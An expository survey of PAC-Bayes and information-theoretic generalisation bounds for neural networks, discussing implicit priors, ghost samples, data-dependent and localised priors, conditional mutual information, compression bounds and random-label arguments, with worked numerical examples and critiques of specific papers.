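This is the data-processing inequality. The bounds remain valid with the smaller quantity because we can treat the functions as the algorithm's outputs. The earlier algorithm that always returned A and stored a copy of its training example had 1.10 nats of information in its parameters but none in its function. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* gives an example with a larger reduction. If a linear model averages its predictions over all orderings of its inputs, only the average of its weights affects those predictions. For a model with 1,000 weights, we can then compare one-dimensional Gaussians instead of 1,000-dimensional ones. In the noisy-mean example, this would reduce 347 nats to 0.35.

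Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, turn the inequality into an exact equation. They split the KL divergence between two parameter distributions into a divergence between the functions they produce and an average divergence among parameters that produce the same function. With the implicit prior as the second distribution, averaging over training sets gives

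I(Φ;Train) = I(f;Train) + I(Φ;Train|f).

The last term is the information in the parameters that has no effect on predictions. Honavar and colleagues also show how to remove this excess from any PAC-Bayes bound by keeping the probability of each function but dividing it among equivalent parameters in the same proportions as the prior does. For a density concentrated around one arrangement of h hidden units, this removes about ln(h!) if the prior is symmetric.

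They present this as a property of the existing PAC-Bayes theorem, not as a new bound, and it doesn't remove the practical difficulty. Dziugaite and Roy had already noted that the divergence between functions is what matters, but that the space of functions a network can compute is too complicated to work with directly.

Moving from parameters to functions does not always help either. In the regression example, different parameters always give different functions, so the figure of about 321 nats stays the same. The noiseless threshold also remains infinitely informative, because its exact value can be read from where the function's predictions change.

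Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* by looking only at predictions on a finite set of examples. They draw N pairs of examples, choose one from each pair at random for training, and measure how much the predictions on all 2N reveal about the choices, which is a form of conditional mutual information. A threshold can divide 200 inputs in only 201 ways, so its predictions contain at most ln 201 = 5.3 nats. Their bound then limits the expected gap to 0.33 without added noise. In their test on a network with 3 million parameters, trained deterministically on 4,000 examples, the true gap was about 1% and their bound followed it closely.

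When an algorithm makes continuous predictions, even a finite set of them can contain infinite information. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) handles this case by adding noise to the predictions instead of the weights, then relating the noisy algorithm's generalization gap to the original's. The resulting guarantee is useful if the algorithm is stable, meaning its predictions change little when one training example changes.

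## Can the implicit prior be computed?

In the small examples so far, we could list every training set or work out the average by hand. But for a network trained by SGD, Dziugaite and colleagues know of no formula for the distribution of the parameters across training sets that would let them compute a bound. Any such formula would also need the population as an input, and the population is unknown.

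We can prove a guarantee without knowing the implicit prior p exactly, though. Replacing p with any other valid prior π increases the KL term in the guarantee by only KL(p, π) on average. So it is enough to find a computable prior close to p, or an upper bound on the KL term that p would give.

### Averaging the densities of many runs

The most direct approach is to draw K training sets, run the algorithm on each, and average the K output densities. This requires a known density for each run, such as a Gaussian around the weights that SGD found. We can then score each run by the log ratio of its own density to the average.

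Averaging the densities from K training runs gives an estimate of the mutual information whose bias depends on whether the average includes the run being scored. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole et al., 2019) analyses both versions for learned representations of data, and the same mathematics applies to learned parameters. If the average includes the run, it is at least 1/K times that run's own density, so the log ratio of that density to the average can't exceed ln K, and the expected result is too low. If the average leaves the run out, it is a prior that doesn't depend on that run's training set. The expected result is then the mutual information plus the divergence from the implicit prior to this average, so it is too high.

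The true value lies between the two, which can be very far apart. For example, the mutual information is 347 nats for the earlier algorithm that averages 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions and adds a little noise. The table gives the expected estimates in nats. The estimates in the last column use a single Gaussian instead of the average of densities. This Gaussian is centred on the mean result of the other runs and has the best variance.

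| Number of other runs | Average including the scored run | Average of the other runs only | One Gaussian centred on the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1,000 | 549 |
| 9 | 2.3 | about 930 | 374 |
| 99 | 4.6 | about 880 | 349 |
| 999,999 | 13.8 | about 780 | 347 |

In 1,000 dimensions, the runs land so far apart that each has almost no density where the others are. The two averages would come close to 347 only if another run landed near the scored run, which would take about e³⁴⁷, or 10¹⁵⁰, runs.

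A better estimator can't fully solve this problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that without assumptions about the distributions, K samples can't certify a KL divergence above ln K, which is only 9.2 nats for ten thousand retrained networks. Suppose we know the output density q exactly but have only K draws from the implicit prior p. A different prior could draw from p with probability 1 − 1/K and from q with probability 1/K. The divergence from q to this mixture is at most ln K. But for K of 2 or more, there is at least a one in four chance that all K draws from the mixture come from p, in which case the data can't distinguish the mixture from p. A method that reliably avoids overstating the divergence for the mixture must therefore usually report at most ln K for p as well.

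This limit applies to proofs that the divergence is large. A generalisation guarantee needs an upper bound on the divergence, so a few runs can still help. In the table, a Gaussian centred on 99 other runs comes within 2 nats of the optimum. The guarantee with this prior holds whether or not the implicit prior is Gaussian, although a poor fit would make it looser.

### Gaussian priors and ghost samples

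Suppose SGD finds weights w, and the output density is a Gaussian around w with variance σ² in each of d directions. Take as the prior a Gaussian with centre m and variance s². The divergence is

KL = (‖w − m‖² + dσ²)/(2s²) − d/2 + d ln(s/σ).

For a fixed s, the centre m matters only through the squared distance ‖w − m‖², so the best centre is the expected value of w over training sets. The distance term then averages V/(2s²), where V is the variance of the learned weights across training sets, summed over all directions. If the weights hardly change from one training set to another, this average is small, however far they move during training.

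For a neural network, the expected weights are useless if we average over random initializations as well as training sets, because different initializations arrange the hidden units differently. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore fix the random seed and average only over training sets.

That average still depends on the unknown population. Training on a ghost sample with the same seed gives an estimate of it. The resulting weights have the right expected value, but they vary around it as much as w does, so the expected squared distance doubles from V to 2V. Averaging the weights from K ghost runs reduces this distance to (1 + 1/K)V, but each run needs its own ghost sample. The last column of the table above gives the resulting values for the noisy mean.

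Anyone with that much extra data could train on it or use it for testing instead. With a test set of 10,000 examples, the population error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.012 above the measured error rate. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this objection and use ghost samples only to study how SGD generalises, not to obtain the tightest guarantee for one network.

### Letting part of the training set choose the prior

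The first m training examples can help choose the prior, as long as the bound measures the training loss only on the other N − m. The algorithm itself still trains on all N. The best prior is now the average of the output density over training sets that begin with those m examples. Its expected cost is the information that the remaining examples add to the parameters:

I(Φ;Train | first m examples)

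Conditioning reduces the information, but the bound then divides it by N − m instead of N. Dziugaite and colleagues show that conditioning tightens the bound if the information per example falls by enough to offset any rise in the measured training loss and the increase from dividing ln(1/δ) by a smaller number.

Conditioning on half the points doesn't help in the noisy-mean example. It reduces the information from 347 to 203 nats, but only 5,000 points remain in the bound, so the information per point rises from 0.035 to 0.041 nats. Every point has the same influence on the average, so none is especially worth conditioning on.

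SGD with a shrinking learning rate is different, because early examples can matter much more than late ones. Dziugaite and colleagues show this with a linear classification problem that has 100 training examples. Each input x has a part that reveals its label y (+1 or −1) and 1,000 coordinates of pure noise. The weights start at zero, and step t adds yx/t to them, so the noise in the first example is weighted 100 times as heavily as the noise in the last. Finally, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the 1,000 weights on the noise coordinates.

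The paper reports that the expected bound with the implicit prior is at least 1.1, which is vacuous, and that conditioning on the first 24 examples lowers it to about 0.15. However, the paper's stated variance of 4 for the final noise doesn't reproduce these figures, because the lower limit for the implicit prior would then be only 0.32. With a variance of 1, this limit is 1.06, conditioning on 24 examples is indeed the best choice, and the bound is then about 0.10. At this variance, the parameters contain 49.8 nats of information about the whole training set, of which only 1.0 remains once we know the first 24 examples.

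So the implicit prior is the best prior that uses no training data, but it can still give a vacuous bound when a prior that uses some of the data gives a useful one. This is a new reason to use data in the prior, since earlier work used part of the training set only to estimate the implicit prior.

For neural networks, Dziugaite and colleagues approximate the conditional average with two coupled SGD runs. Both start from the same weights and process the same first examples in the same order. The main run continues through the full training set, while the second trains only on the initial part. The second run's weights become the centre of the prior. The coupled runs ended much closer together than two separate SGD runs usually do. In three experiments on small images, a run on 40% of the training data predicted the final weights as well as a run that also had a ghost sample, and the ghost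 sample gave no clear advantage at higher percentages.

A 2021 paper used this method to get an error bound of about 11% for a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The best earlier bound it cites, by Zhou and colleagues in 2019, was 46%. Both bounds apply to networks with random noise in their weights. Training to a lower error made the bound looser, because the extra steps changed the weights in ways the shorter run didn't predict.

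The simple shape of the Gaussian seems to matter little here. Dziugaite and colleagues also calculated the bound using the ideal prior variance for each weight. This shows how much a better choice of variances could help, though it isn't a valid guarantee because they chose the variances after training. At the best split of the data, the ideal variances barely improved the bound. Most of the remaining penalty came from the distance between the predicted and final weights.

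Training the network to minimise the bound directly can give much tighter bounds. Dziugaite and colleagues did this for a network with two hidden layers on MNIST. With a prior centred on the random starting weights, the test error was 11.6% and the bound was 30.3%. With a prior learned from 70% of the training data, the test error fell to 2.2% and the bound to 3.1%. Another group had reported a bound of 2.3% with a prior centred on the starting weights, but Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it.

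On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same approach gave an error bound of about 23% for a network with a test error of about 20%. An ordinary SGD network of the same design had a test error of about 16%. These tighter bounds are for a different algorithm, which gives up some accuracy to get a better guarantee, so they don't show how tight a bound the implicit prior would give for ordinary SGD.

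### Comparing runs with each other

We can also limit the cost of the implicit prior without constructing it. KL divergence is convex, so the divergence from one output density to an average of densities is at most the average of the separate divergences:

KL(p(Φ|Train), p(Φ)) ≤ E[ KL(p(Φ|Train), p(Φ|Train′)) ], with Train′ ∼ Popᴺ

Here Train′ is a ghost sample. This inequality holds for each training set, so it can go straight into a PAC-Bayes bound.

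If we also average over Train, the right side becomes the average divergence between runs, which exceeds the mutual information by the average divergence from the implicit prior to an output density. In the population of three examples, the average divergence between runs is 0.68 nats and the mutual information is 0.29. For the noisy mean, the figures are 1,000 and 347 nats. For Gibbs posteriors, the expected gap found earlier is exactly the average divergence between runs divided by γ, the weight on the training loss.

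The inequality links the implicit prior to stability, the property that changing one training example hardly changes the output. Differential privacy, developed to protect the people whose data an algorithm uses, is a strict form of stability. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. Changing all N examples one at a time turns any training set into any other, so the log ratio between the output densities for two training sets is at most εN. The divergence from an output density to the implicit prior is therefore also at most εN.

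With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 100 nats. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2018) uses a sharper result that allows a small probability of failure. If that probability is 0.05, we can treat the output as independent of the training set with a correction of 1.9 nats.

Such strong privacy is hard to combine with accurate learning. For losses between 0 and 1, one draw from a Gibbs posterior is 2γ/N-differentially private, so with N = 10,000 training examples, ε = 0.01 requires γ = 50. Raising the training loss by 0.1 then lowers the density by a factor of only e⁵, about 148. In a large network, poor parameters outnumber good ones by a much larger factor.

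Dziugaite and Roy therefore require privacy only of the procedure that chooses the prior. This procedure uses the full training set, and the main algorithm can depend on the data without restriction. All N examples still count towards the training loss in the bound. For N = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, choosing the prior this way adds the equivalent of about 65 nats of KL divergence to the bound. The method is worthwhile if the private prior reduces the KL divergence by more than that compared with a fixed prior.

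They propose choosing the centre of the prior with a version of SGD that adds noise at every step. Under some conditions the output approaches a private distribution, though the procedure isn't exactly private. They prove that a centre close enough to a private one also gives a valid bound. The guarantee then depends on knowing how close the output is to a private distribution, which is hard to establish for a neural network. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) instead uses a Gibbs distribution computed from the training data as its prior, and a stability argument to limit how much that dependence on the data adds to the bound.

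### Localised priors for Gibbs posteriors

A Gibbs posterior weights a fixed prior π by exp(−γL̂(Φ, Train)). For his localised prior, Catoni guesses that the average of these densities over training sets looks similar, with the population loss in place of the training loss:

π_β(Φ) ∝ π(Φ) exp(−βL(Φ))

He allows β to be smaller than γ because an average of many densities should be more spread out than each of them.

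We can't compute π_β, because it contains the population loss, but we can limit the cost of using it. Write π̂_β for the same distribution with the training loss in place of the population loss. Catoni proves that, for any output density,

E[ KL(p(Φ|Train), π_β) ] ≤ β E[gap] + E[ KL(p(Φ|Train), π̂_β) ].

The last term involves only known quantities. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), a survey of guarantees for algorithms that learn from the rewards of their own actions, attributes its localised bounds to this step.

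The gap is unknown, but it is also what the PAC-Bayes bound limits, so it appears on both sides and we can solve for it. If the algorithm samples from π̂_β itself, the last term is zero. Catoni's result for classification errors then simplifies to

E[L] ≤ E[L̂] / (1 − 2β/N), for β < N/2.

This bound no longer contains a KL divergence. With N = 10,000 and β = 1,000, the expected population loss is at most 1.25 times the expected training loss, regardless of the number of parameters.

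The number of parameters still matters, because it affects how low the training loss can be. If the loss curves upwards in all d directions around its minimum, a draw from the Gibbs posterior has a training loss about d/(2β) above that minimum. For β = 1,000 and 100 parameters, this is 0.05. Keeping it at 0.05 with a million parameters would require β = 10 million, but with 10,000 examples the bound only allows values below 5,000. Flat directions add less to the loss, so the β actually required depends on the shape of the loss around the minimum. Catoni notes that removing the divergence increases the multiplying factor, here from about 1.05 to 1.25, so localisation helps only when there is enough data for the complexity of the model.

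Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor used the same prior with β = γ and derived a bound on the divergence that depends on neither the population nor the particular training set. As Dziugaite and Roy present it, the bound contains a term γ²/(2N). For N = 10,000, this term is 50 nats when γ = 1,000 and 500,000 nats when γ = 100,000.

Dziugaite and Roy explain why this limit has to be loose. It depends on the population only through γ, so it is the same for real labels and random ones. They found that networks sampled with a high γ generalise well from real data but overfit when the labels are random. A bound that covers both cases must allow for the overfitting, so it is vacuous for the real data too. Although the localised prior adapts to the population, a bound obtained this way doesn't benefit from that.

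### Averaging over the ways to split a doubled sample

The implicit prior is an average over every training set that could be drawn from the population. With the paired examples that Harutyunyan and colleagues used, the average can cover fewer training sets. Once the N pairs are fixed, a coin flip for each pair decides which example is used for training, so there are only 2ᴺ possible training sets. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, allow the prior to depend on all 2N examples but not on the coin flips. The best such prior is the average of the 2ᴺ output densities.

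The expected KL divergence of the algorithm's output distribution from this average is the conditional mutual information between the parameters and the coin flips, given the pairs. Each output distribution has weight 2⁻ᴺ in the average, so the divergence is at most N ln 2, even for deterministic algorithms with real-valued parameters. The expected divergence is also never more than the ordinary mutual information between the parameters and the training set.

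The earlier algorithm learned a threshold from 100 inputs by returning the smallest one with label 1, and its ordinary mutual information was infinite. Once we know all 200 inputs, we are uncertain only about which of them it returned. The smallest of these with label 1 has an even chance of being in the training set, and is returned if it is. The next smallest is returned about a quarter of the time, and so on. The conditional mutual information is about 1.4 nats, which limits the expected gap to about 0.17. The actual gap is about 0.01.

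A finite amount of information does not always give a useful bound. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected gap is at most √(2I/N), where I is the conditional mutual information. The maximum value of I is N ln 2, which gives a bound of 1.18, and this is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. The algorithm that stored 10,000 photographs almost reaches this maximum, with about 6,900 nats of conditional mutual information and 138,000 nats of ordinary mutual information. For the noisy mean, conditioning reduces the information from 347 nats to at most 203. But the bound on the gap still rises from 0.13 to 0.20, because this formula gives a looser bound than Xu and Raginsky's for the same amount of information.

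Listing all 2ᴺ training sets is impossible in practice, since there are about 10³⁰ of them for N = 100. For some classes of algorithm, however, the KL divergence of the output distribution from the implicit prior has a simple upper bound. Grünwald and colleagues consider classifiers with finite VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For a suitably chosen algorithm that minimises the training loss, the divergence is at most about d ln(2N). A similar bound, k ln(2N), applies if k of the training examples are enough to reconstruct the output. For the threshold, where d and k are 1, both bounds give the 5.3 nats found earlier.

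No approximation to the implicit prior could give a limit like this for every such class. Grünwald and colleagues cite Livni and Moran's proof about one class with finite VC dimension. For any algorithm using this class, there is a population for which either the population loss exceeds 1/4 or the KL divergence is arbitrarily large. This holds for every prior that doesn't depend on the training set, including the implicit prior. Conditioning on the doubled sample avoids the problem because the prior then only has to cover the outputs that those 2N examples make possible.

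Recent versions of the bound measure information in the losses, not in the parameters. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, start from a version that treats each pair separately:

size of expected gap ≤ (1/N) × Σ √(2 × Iᵢ)

Here Iᵢ is the information that the model's two losses on pair i give about which of the two examples was in the training set, given all the pairs. No Iᵢ can exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because a single coin flip decides which example goes into the training set. Each term can therefore be estimated by repeating the training on the same pairs with new coin flips, without the huge number of runs needed to measure hundreds of nats. The result limits the gap averaged over training sets, but not the gap for any particular one. Futami and Fujisawa extend this approach to measures that depend on a whole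 batch of examples, such as the average loss on the worst few per cent.

### A prior over populations

Another way to deal with an unknown population is to put a distribution over possible populations and run the algorithm on each. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) does this with a Dirichlet process, a standard distribution over probability distributions. Running the algorithm on populations drawn from the process gives a fixed prior over parameters. Conditioning the process on the training set shifts it towards the observed examples, and running the algorithm on draws from the updated process gives the output density.

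By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two parameter distributions is at most the divergence between the two distributions over populations. This step is correct, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But Vashishtha then divides the space of examples into a finite number of cells and computes the divergence only from the cells' probabilities. Merging examples into cells discards information and can't increase a KL divergence, so the computed value is a lower bound on the divergence between the distributions over populations, while the proof needs an upper bound.

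The error is obvious with a single cell. Every population gives that cell probability 1, so the computed divergence is zero. With 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the theorem would then limit any algorithm it covers, including one that memorises random labels, to a generalisation gap of about 0.9 percentage points.

Using the full divergence doesn't make the bound valid, because the divergence is infinite for the continuous starting distributions that the paper recommends. It is infinite because populations drawn from the updated process give positive probability to the exact training examples, which populations drawn from the original process almost never do. The paper reports error bounds of 8.8% to 9.4% on MNIST for networks with up to 4.2 million parameters, but these are not valid guarantees because they rely on the cell calculation.

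## Does the implicit prior explain why trained models generalise?

Explaining generalisation by a PAC-Bayes bound with the implicit prior may assume what it is supposed to explain. The explanation is that a trained model does well on new data because its parameters are close to the ones we should have expected. But the implicit prior is an average over training sets from the population in question, so it already favours parameters that work well on that population.

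### What the implicit prior takes for granted

More precisely, a draw from the implicit prior has the same expected population loss as the trained model. Suppose a classifier trained on 60,000 images mislabels 2% of new images on average. Parameters drawn from the implicit prior, independently of the training set, also mislabel 2% on average. By Markov's inequality, at least half of these draws have an error rate below 4%.

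A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every output density, so we can apply it to an algorithm that returns a draw from the implicit prior. The KL divergence is then zero. If these draws mislabel 2% of the training set, McAllester's bound with δ = 0.05 limits their population loss to about 2.25%. But each draw is a model trained on a ghost sample. It has never seen the training set, which therefore serves as its test set. The bound only restates the model's test score, which doesn't explain why the model works.

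Part of the argument is not circular, though. Mutual information is defined without reference to the loss, yet low mutual information implies a small generalisation gap by Xu and Raginsky's bound. This explains why the training loss is a good guide to the population loss, but not why the training loss is low when the parameters contain so little information about the training examples. The earlier algorithms that always returned A or always returned B both had zero mutual information, and only the population accounts for the difference in their losses.

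### The same algorithm on random labels

If we keep the images, the network and the training procedure but replace every label with a coin flip, a large enough network can still fit its training set, but no model can be right more than half the time on new images. The code is the same with real labels or random ones, so it alone can't explain why the network generalises when the labels are real.

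The implicit prior differs between real and random labels. A typical draw from it classifies a fresh training set well when the labels are real, but gets about half of the examples wrong when they are random.

The information in the parameters changes too, and we can calculate a minimum for the random case. If the N training images are all different, their labels are N independent coin flips, which amount to N ln 2 nats. Anyone with the images can use a network that fits them all to recover every label, so its parameters must contain at least N ln 2 nats about the training set, or 0.69 nats per example. The average KL divergence to a valid prior can't be less than this mutual information, and McAllester's bound becomes vacuous at 0.18 nats per example, so no choice of prior gives a useful bound on average here.

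For the 55,000 digits that Dziugaite and Roy used, this minimum is about 38,100 nats, over seven times the 5,144 nats they measured with real labels. Their prior didn't depend on the labels, so this comparison is not circular. The network therefore fitted the real labels with far less information than it would need to memorise random ones.

The implicit prior therefore depends on the population of training sets as well as on SGD. The claim that SGD prefers parameters that generalise is true for only one of these two populations.

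### How much probability good models need

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* that any prior that gives a strong guarantee must already favour models that fit the data. They consider bounds that depend on the output density only through its average training loss and its divergence from the prior, which include most PAC-Bayes bounds, such as McAllester's. For a given prior and training set, the lowest such bound any output density can achieve depends only on how the training loss is distributed under the prior.

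To see why, we can start with any output density and, within each group of parameter settings that have the same training loss, redistribute the probability in proportion to the prior. This leaves the average training loss unchanged and can't increase the divergence, so the bound is at least as good as before. The only remaining choice is how much probability to give each level of training loss. The number of parameters and the source of the data matter only through their effect on the distribution of that loss.

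At the optimum, the KL term is a divergence between two distributions over a single number, the training loss. This may explain why some experimenters found that the term did not grow with the size of the network. Their priors were trained on part of the data, and larger networks had lower losses from the start, so there was less to gain from moving probability to better models.

The average loss under the prior is a poor guide to the guarantee. Picard-Weibel and colleagues illustrate this with a bound due to Catoni, for losses between 0 and 1:

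L ≤ L̂ + ( KL + ln(1/δ) )/γ + γ/(8N)

Suppose N = 500, γ = 100 and δ = 0.05, and the prior gives equal probability to two predictors with training losses of 0 and 0.5. The best output density puts nearly all its probability on the predictor with zero loss, and the bound is 0.062. A prior that puts all its probability on one predictor with a training loss of 0.1 has a lower average loss (0.1 rather than 0.25) but a higher bound, 0.155. The bound depends on how much probability the prior gives to very good predictors.

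They then calculate how much prior probability is needed to guarantee 1.5% error with 60,000 examples and δ = 0.035. Their theorem requires the prior to give predictors with a training error of at most 1.67% a probability of at least 5.4 × 10⁻¹². (The paper prints 1.65% and 5.3 × 10⁻¹², which don't quite match its formula.) A numerical calculation is stricter, requiring a probability of about 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ for predictors with less than 1% error.

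These probabilities are tiny, but far larger than an uninformed prior would give. A model that guesses each of 60,000 digits independently has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ of making so few mistakes. Picard-Weibel and colleagues also imagine a much better-informed prior, in which the images are already sorted into equal groups that each contain only one digit, and every group is labelled at random. The table gives the guarantee for the correct labelling. Its last column uses McAllester's general bound with λ = 1, which doubles the training loss but has a smaller KL term.

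| What the prior leaves to chance | Probability of the correct labelling | Catoni's bound, best γ | McAllester's bound, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten classes is which digit | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2% | 0.06% |
| The labels of 20 groups | 10⁻²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| The labels of 100 groups | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 4.4% | 0.78% |
| The labels of 400 groups | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The required probability therefore depends heavily on the bound. With McAllester's bound, a guarantee of 1.5% needs a probability of only about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ on predictors with no training errors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds require less, so their figure of 10⁻¹² is not a general threshold. But even a prior that leaves 400 labels to chance must first sort the images correctly, and its ability to do so still needs an explanation.

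The implicit prior easily meets all these requirements. In the example with a 2% error rate, it puts at least half of its probability on models with less than 4% error.

In practice, the prior usually gets its knowledge from being trained on part of the training set. Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked 14 published results that used such priors. For each, they took the model at the centre of the prior and computed an ordinary test-set bound for it on the remaining data. This bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bound in 13 of the 14 cases. For one network on MNIST, the PAC-Bayes bound was 1.55% and the test bound was 1.20%. The exception was a dataset on electricity prices, where the PAC-Bayes bound was 22.3% and the test bound was 22.9%. They conclude that PAC-Bayes, when used this way, "witnesses generalisation rather than providing insight". Their comparison didn't include the implicit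 prior.

### Understanding an algorithm or certifying a model

Dziugaite and colleagues defend using knowledge of the population to study SGD. They used ghost samples for this purpose, not to certify a particular classifier. They write that a test set "merely certifies that a learned classifier generalizes". If the classifier generalises because of favourable properties of the population, a bound that explains why it generalises must include those properties. Some of them, such as the implicit prior, have to be estimated from additional data.

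This is a good reason to include the population in the explanation. The implicit prior is still not a complete explanation, because we can't tell from the average output of SGD which properties of the population produced it. But we can learn something about the algorithm from estimates of that average. Dziugaite and colleagues infer from their coupled runs that most of the variation in SGD arises early in training, which they could not have learned from a test score.

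The implicit prior also limits every other explanation of this type. On a given population, replacing the implicit prior p with another fixed prior π adds KL(p, π) to the average divergence. So if the expected bound is vacuous with the implicit prior, it is vacuous with every fixed prior. If the implicit prior gives a good bound, a prior chosen without knowledge of the population still may not give one nearly as good.

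### A prior for many populations

One compromise is to specify a set of possible populations and choose the prior π that minimises the largest expected divergence across them. For population j, the expected divergence from π is Iⱼ + KL(pⱼ, π), where pⱼ is the algorithm's implicit prior on that population and Iⱼ is its mutual information there.

For a finite set of populations, the best π is a weighted average of the pⱼ. This average is also the implicit prior for an experiment in which someone draws a population at random and then draws the training set from it. With k populations, an equally weighted average is at most ln k nats worse than the implicit prior for the actual population.

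The noisy-mean example, with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, shows how much this loosens McAllester's bound. The last column gives the combined contribution of the KL and confidence terms to the bound, with δ = 0.05.

| What we know about the true mean | Worst-case expected divergence (nats) | Added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 347 | 0.19 |
| It is 0 in every coordinate or 0.1 in every coordinate | 347 | 0.19 |
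| Each coordinate is separately 0 or 0.1 | 1,040 | 0.58 |
| Each coordinate is anywhere between −1 and 1 | about 3,900 | 2.2 (vacuous) |

Allowing for two possible populations instead of one raises the penalty by only 0.7 nats. The third row covers 2¹⁰⁰⁰ populations and still gives a useful bound if the training loss is small. A prior like this explains more than the implicit prior does, because it identifies a property that many populations share and shows that this property is enough for generalisation.

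The method fails if the set includes every possible labelling of the inputs. For an algorithm that fits its training labels perfectly, the minimum of N ln 2 nats from the random-label case then applies to at least one labelling, whatever the prior. We therefore have to exclude some populations, but the worst-case method provides no rule for choosing which.

### Short programs and compressed networks

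McAllester offers a prior that requires no list of populations. Take a classifier f written in the programming language Python, and let |f| be its length in bits after any compression. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier satisfies

L(f) ≤ (10/9)( L̂(f) + (5Lmax/N)( (ln 2)|f| + ln(1/δ) ) ).

This is the earlier bound for single predictors with the prior P(f) = 2^(−|f|), so each extra bit halves the prior probability. The proof, for losses between 0 and 1, gives each f a share δP(f) of the failure probability, as in Langford and Blum's argument. By a version of the Chernoff bound, the training loss of f is below L(f) by more than

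√( 2L(f)(−ln(δP(f)))/N )

with probability at most δP(f). The population loss appears on both sides of the resulting inequality, and McAllester solves for it using √(ab) ≤ a/(2λ) + λb/2 with λ = 5.

With 60,000 training examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, a 100-byte program has a guaranteed error rate of at most 5.2%. The bound rises to 51% for a 1,000-byte program and becomes vacuous at about 1,950 bytes. The program can call a standard library of any size, and the library doesn't count towards the program's length, provided that it doesn't depend on the training set. A library of image-processing routines could make a good classifier much shorter, so much of the information in the prior may be in the library.

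McAllester calls this the "free lunch theorem", in contrast to the no-free-lunch theorem. In his version of that theorem, no algorithm can predict the labels of inputs it hasn't seen if someone picks the correct labelling uniformly from all possible functions. The two results are compatible because the guarantee still holds when the labels are random, but no program short enough to benefit from it fits the training data. For 60,000 random binary labels, the chance that any program shorter than 1,950 bytes fits them all is below 2⁻⁴⁴⁰⁰⁰.

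A neural network's parameters need far more than 1,950 bytes, so this approach works only if they compress well. McAllester cites Zhou and colleagues (2019), who used compression to get bounds below 100% error on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A second 2022 paper led by Lotfi, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built on their techniques. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, it achieved tight bounds for deep networks by using a prior that favoured compressible networks and didn't depend on the data.

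This is evidence that a fixed prior can partly explain why trained models generalise. Since the prior didn't depend on the data, the networks' compressibility is a finding about training on real data, not an assumption about the population. Picard-Weibel and colleagues credit the idea of compression rather than PAC-Bayes. The bound gives a guarantee for classifiers with short descriptions, but it doesn't explain why such classifiers exist for real images or why SGD finds them.

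### The functions that random networks compute

The distribution of a network's starting weights is another fixed prior. Each draw of weights determines a function, so this distribution also gives a distribution over functions, which can be far from uniform.

A single artificial neuron with two inputs is simple enough to calculate by hand. Each input is −1 or +1, and the neuron outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁, w₂ and b are each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 possible functions from inputs to outputs.

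| Functions | How many | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or dependent on one input only | 6 | 10.8% |
| One input pair has a different output from the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Dependent on whether the two inputs are equal | 2 | 0 |

Suppose we see three of the four input pairs, and all have the output +1. The two functions that fit are the constant +1 and the function that gives −1 only on the last pair. The neuron's prior makes the constant 2.5 times as likely as the other function, so it predicts +1 for the last pair with probability 0.71. A uniform prior over functions would give 0.5.

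Larger networks seem to have a related preference. Ebtekar and colleagues cite *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2025) as one indication that modern networks favour simple functions. They also describe a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that, in wide feedforward networks, functions that a much narrower network could compute take up a disproportionately large part of the parameter space.

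The connection to PAC-Bayes is easiest to see for random search, which draws new weights until a network fits the training set perfectly. Its output density is the starting distribution restricted to the networks that fit, so the KL divergence between the two is ln(1/q), where q is the probability that a random network fits. With 60,000 examples and a divergence of 1,000 nats, McAllester's bound with λ = 1 guarantees an average test error of at most 3.3%. Buzaglo and colleagues' result helps explain why q need not be too small for a useful guarantee when the network is wide, provided a narrow network could label the data correctly. Ebtekar and colleagues report that random search generalises well in experiments.

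But SGD doesn't search at random, so its output density could be quite different. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open what the bias in parameter space implies for practical training methods. The preference also depends on the architecture. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, very wide, fully connected networks with suitably scaled random weights respond less and less to their inputs as more layers are added. A prior based on very deep networks of this type would give loose or vacuous bounds. The starting distribution is a plausible source of the bias, but this evidence doesn't show that it explains SGD's success.

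### No free lunch

The neuron's preference helps on some functions and hurts on others. Suppose the correct function depends on whether the two inputs are equal. Given the correct outputs for any three input pairs, the neuron always predicts the wrong output for the fourth, because its prior gives the correct function zero probability. Averaged over all 16 functions, its predictions for the unseen pair are right exactly half the time, as they would be with any other prior.

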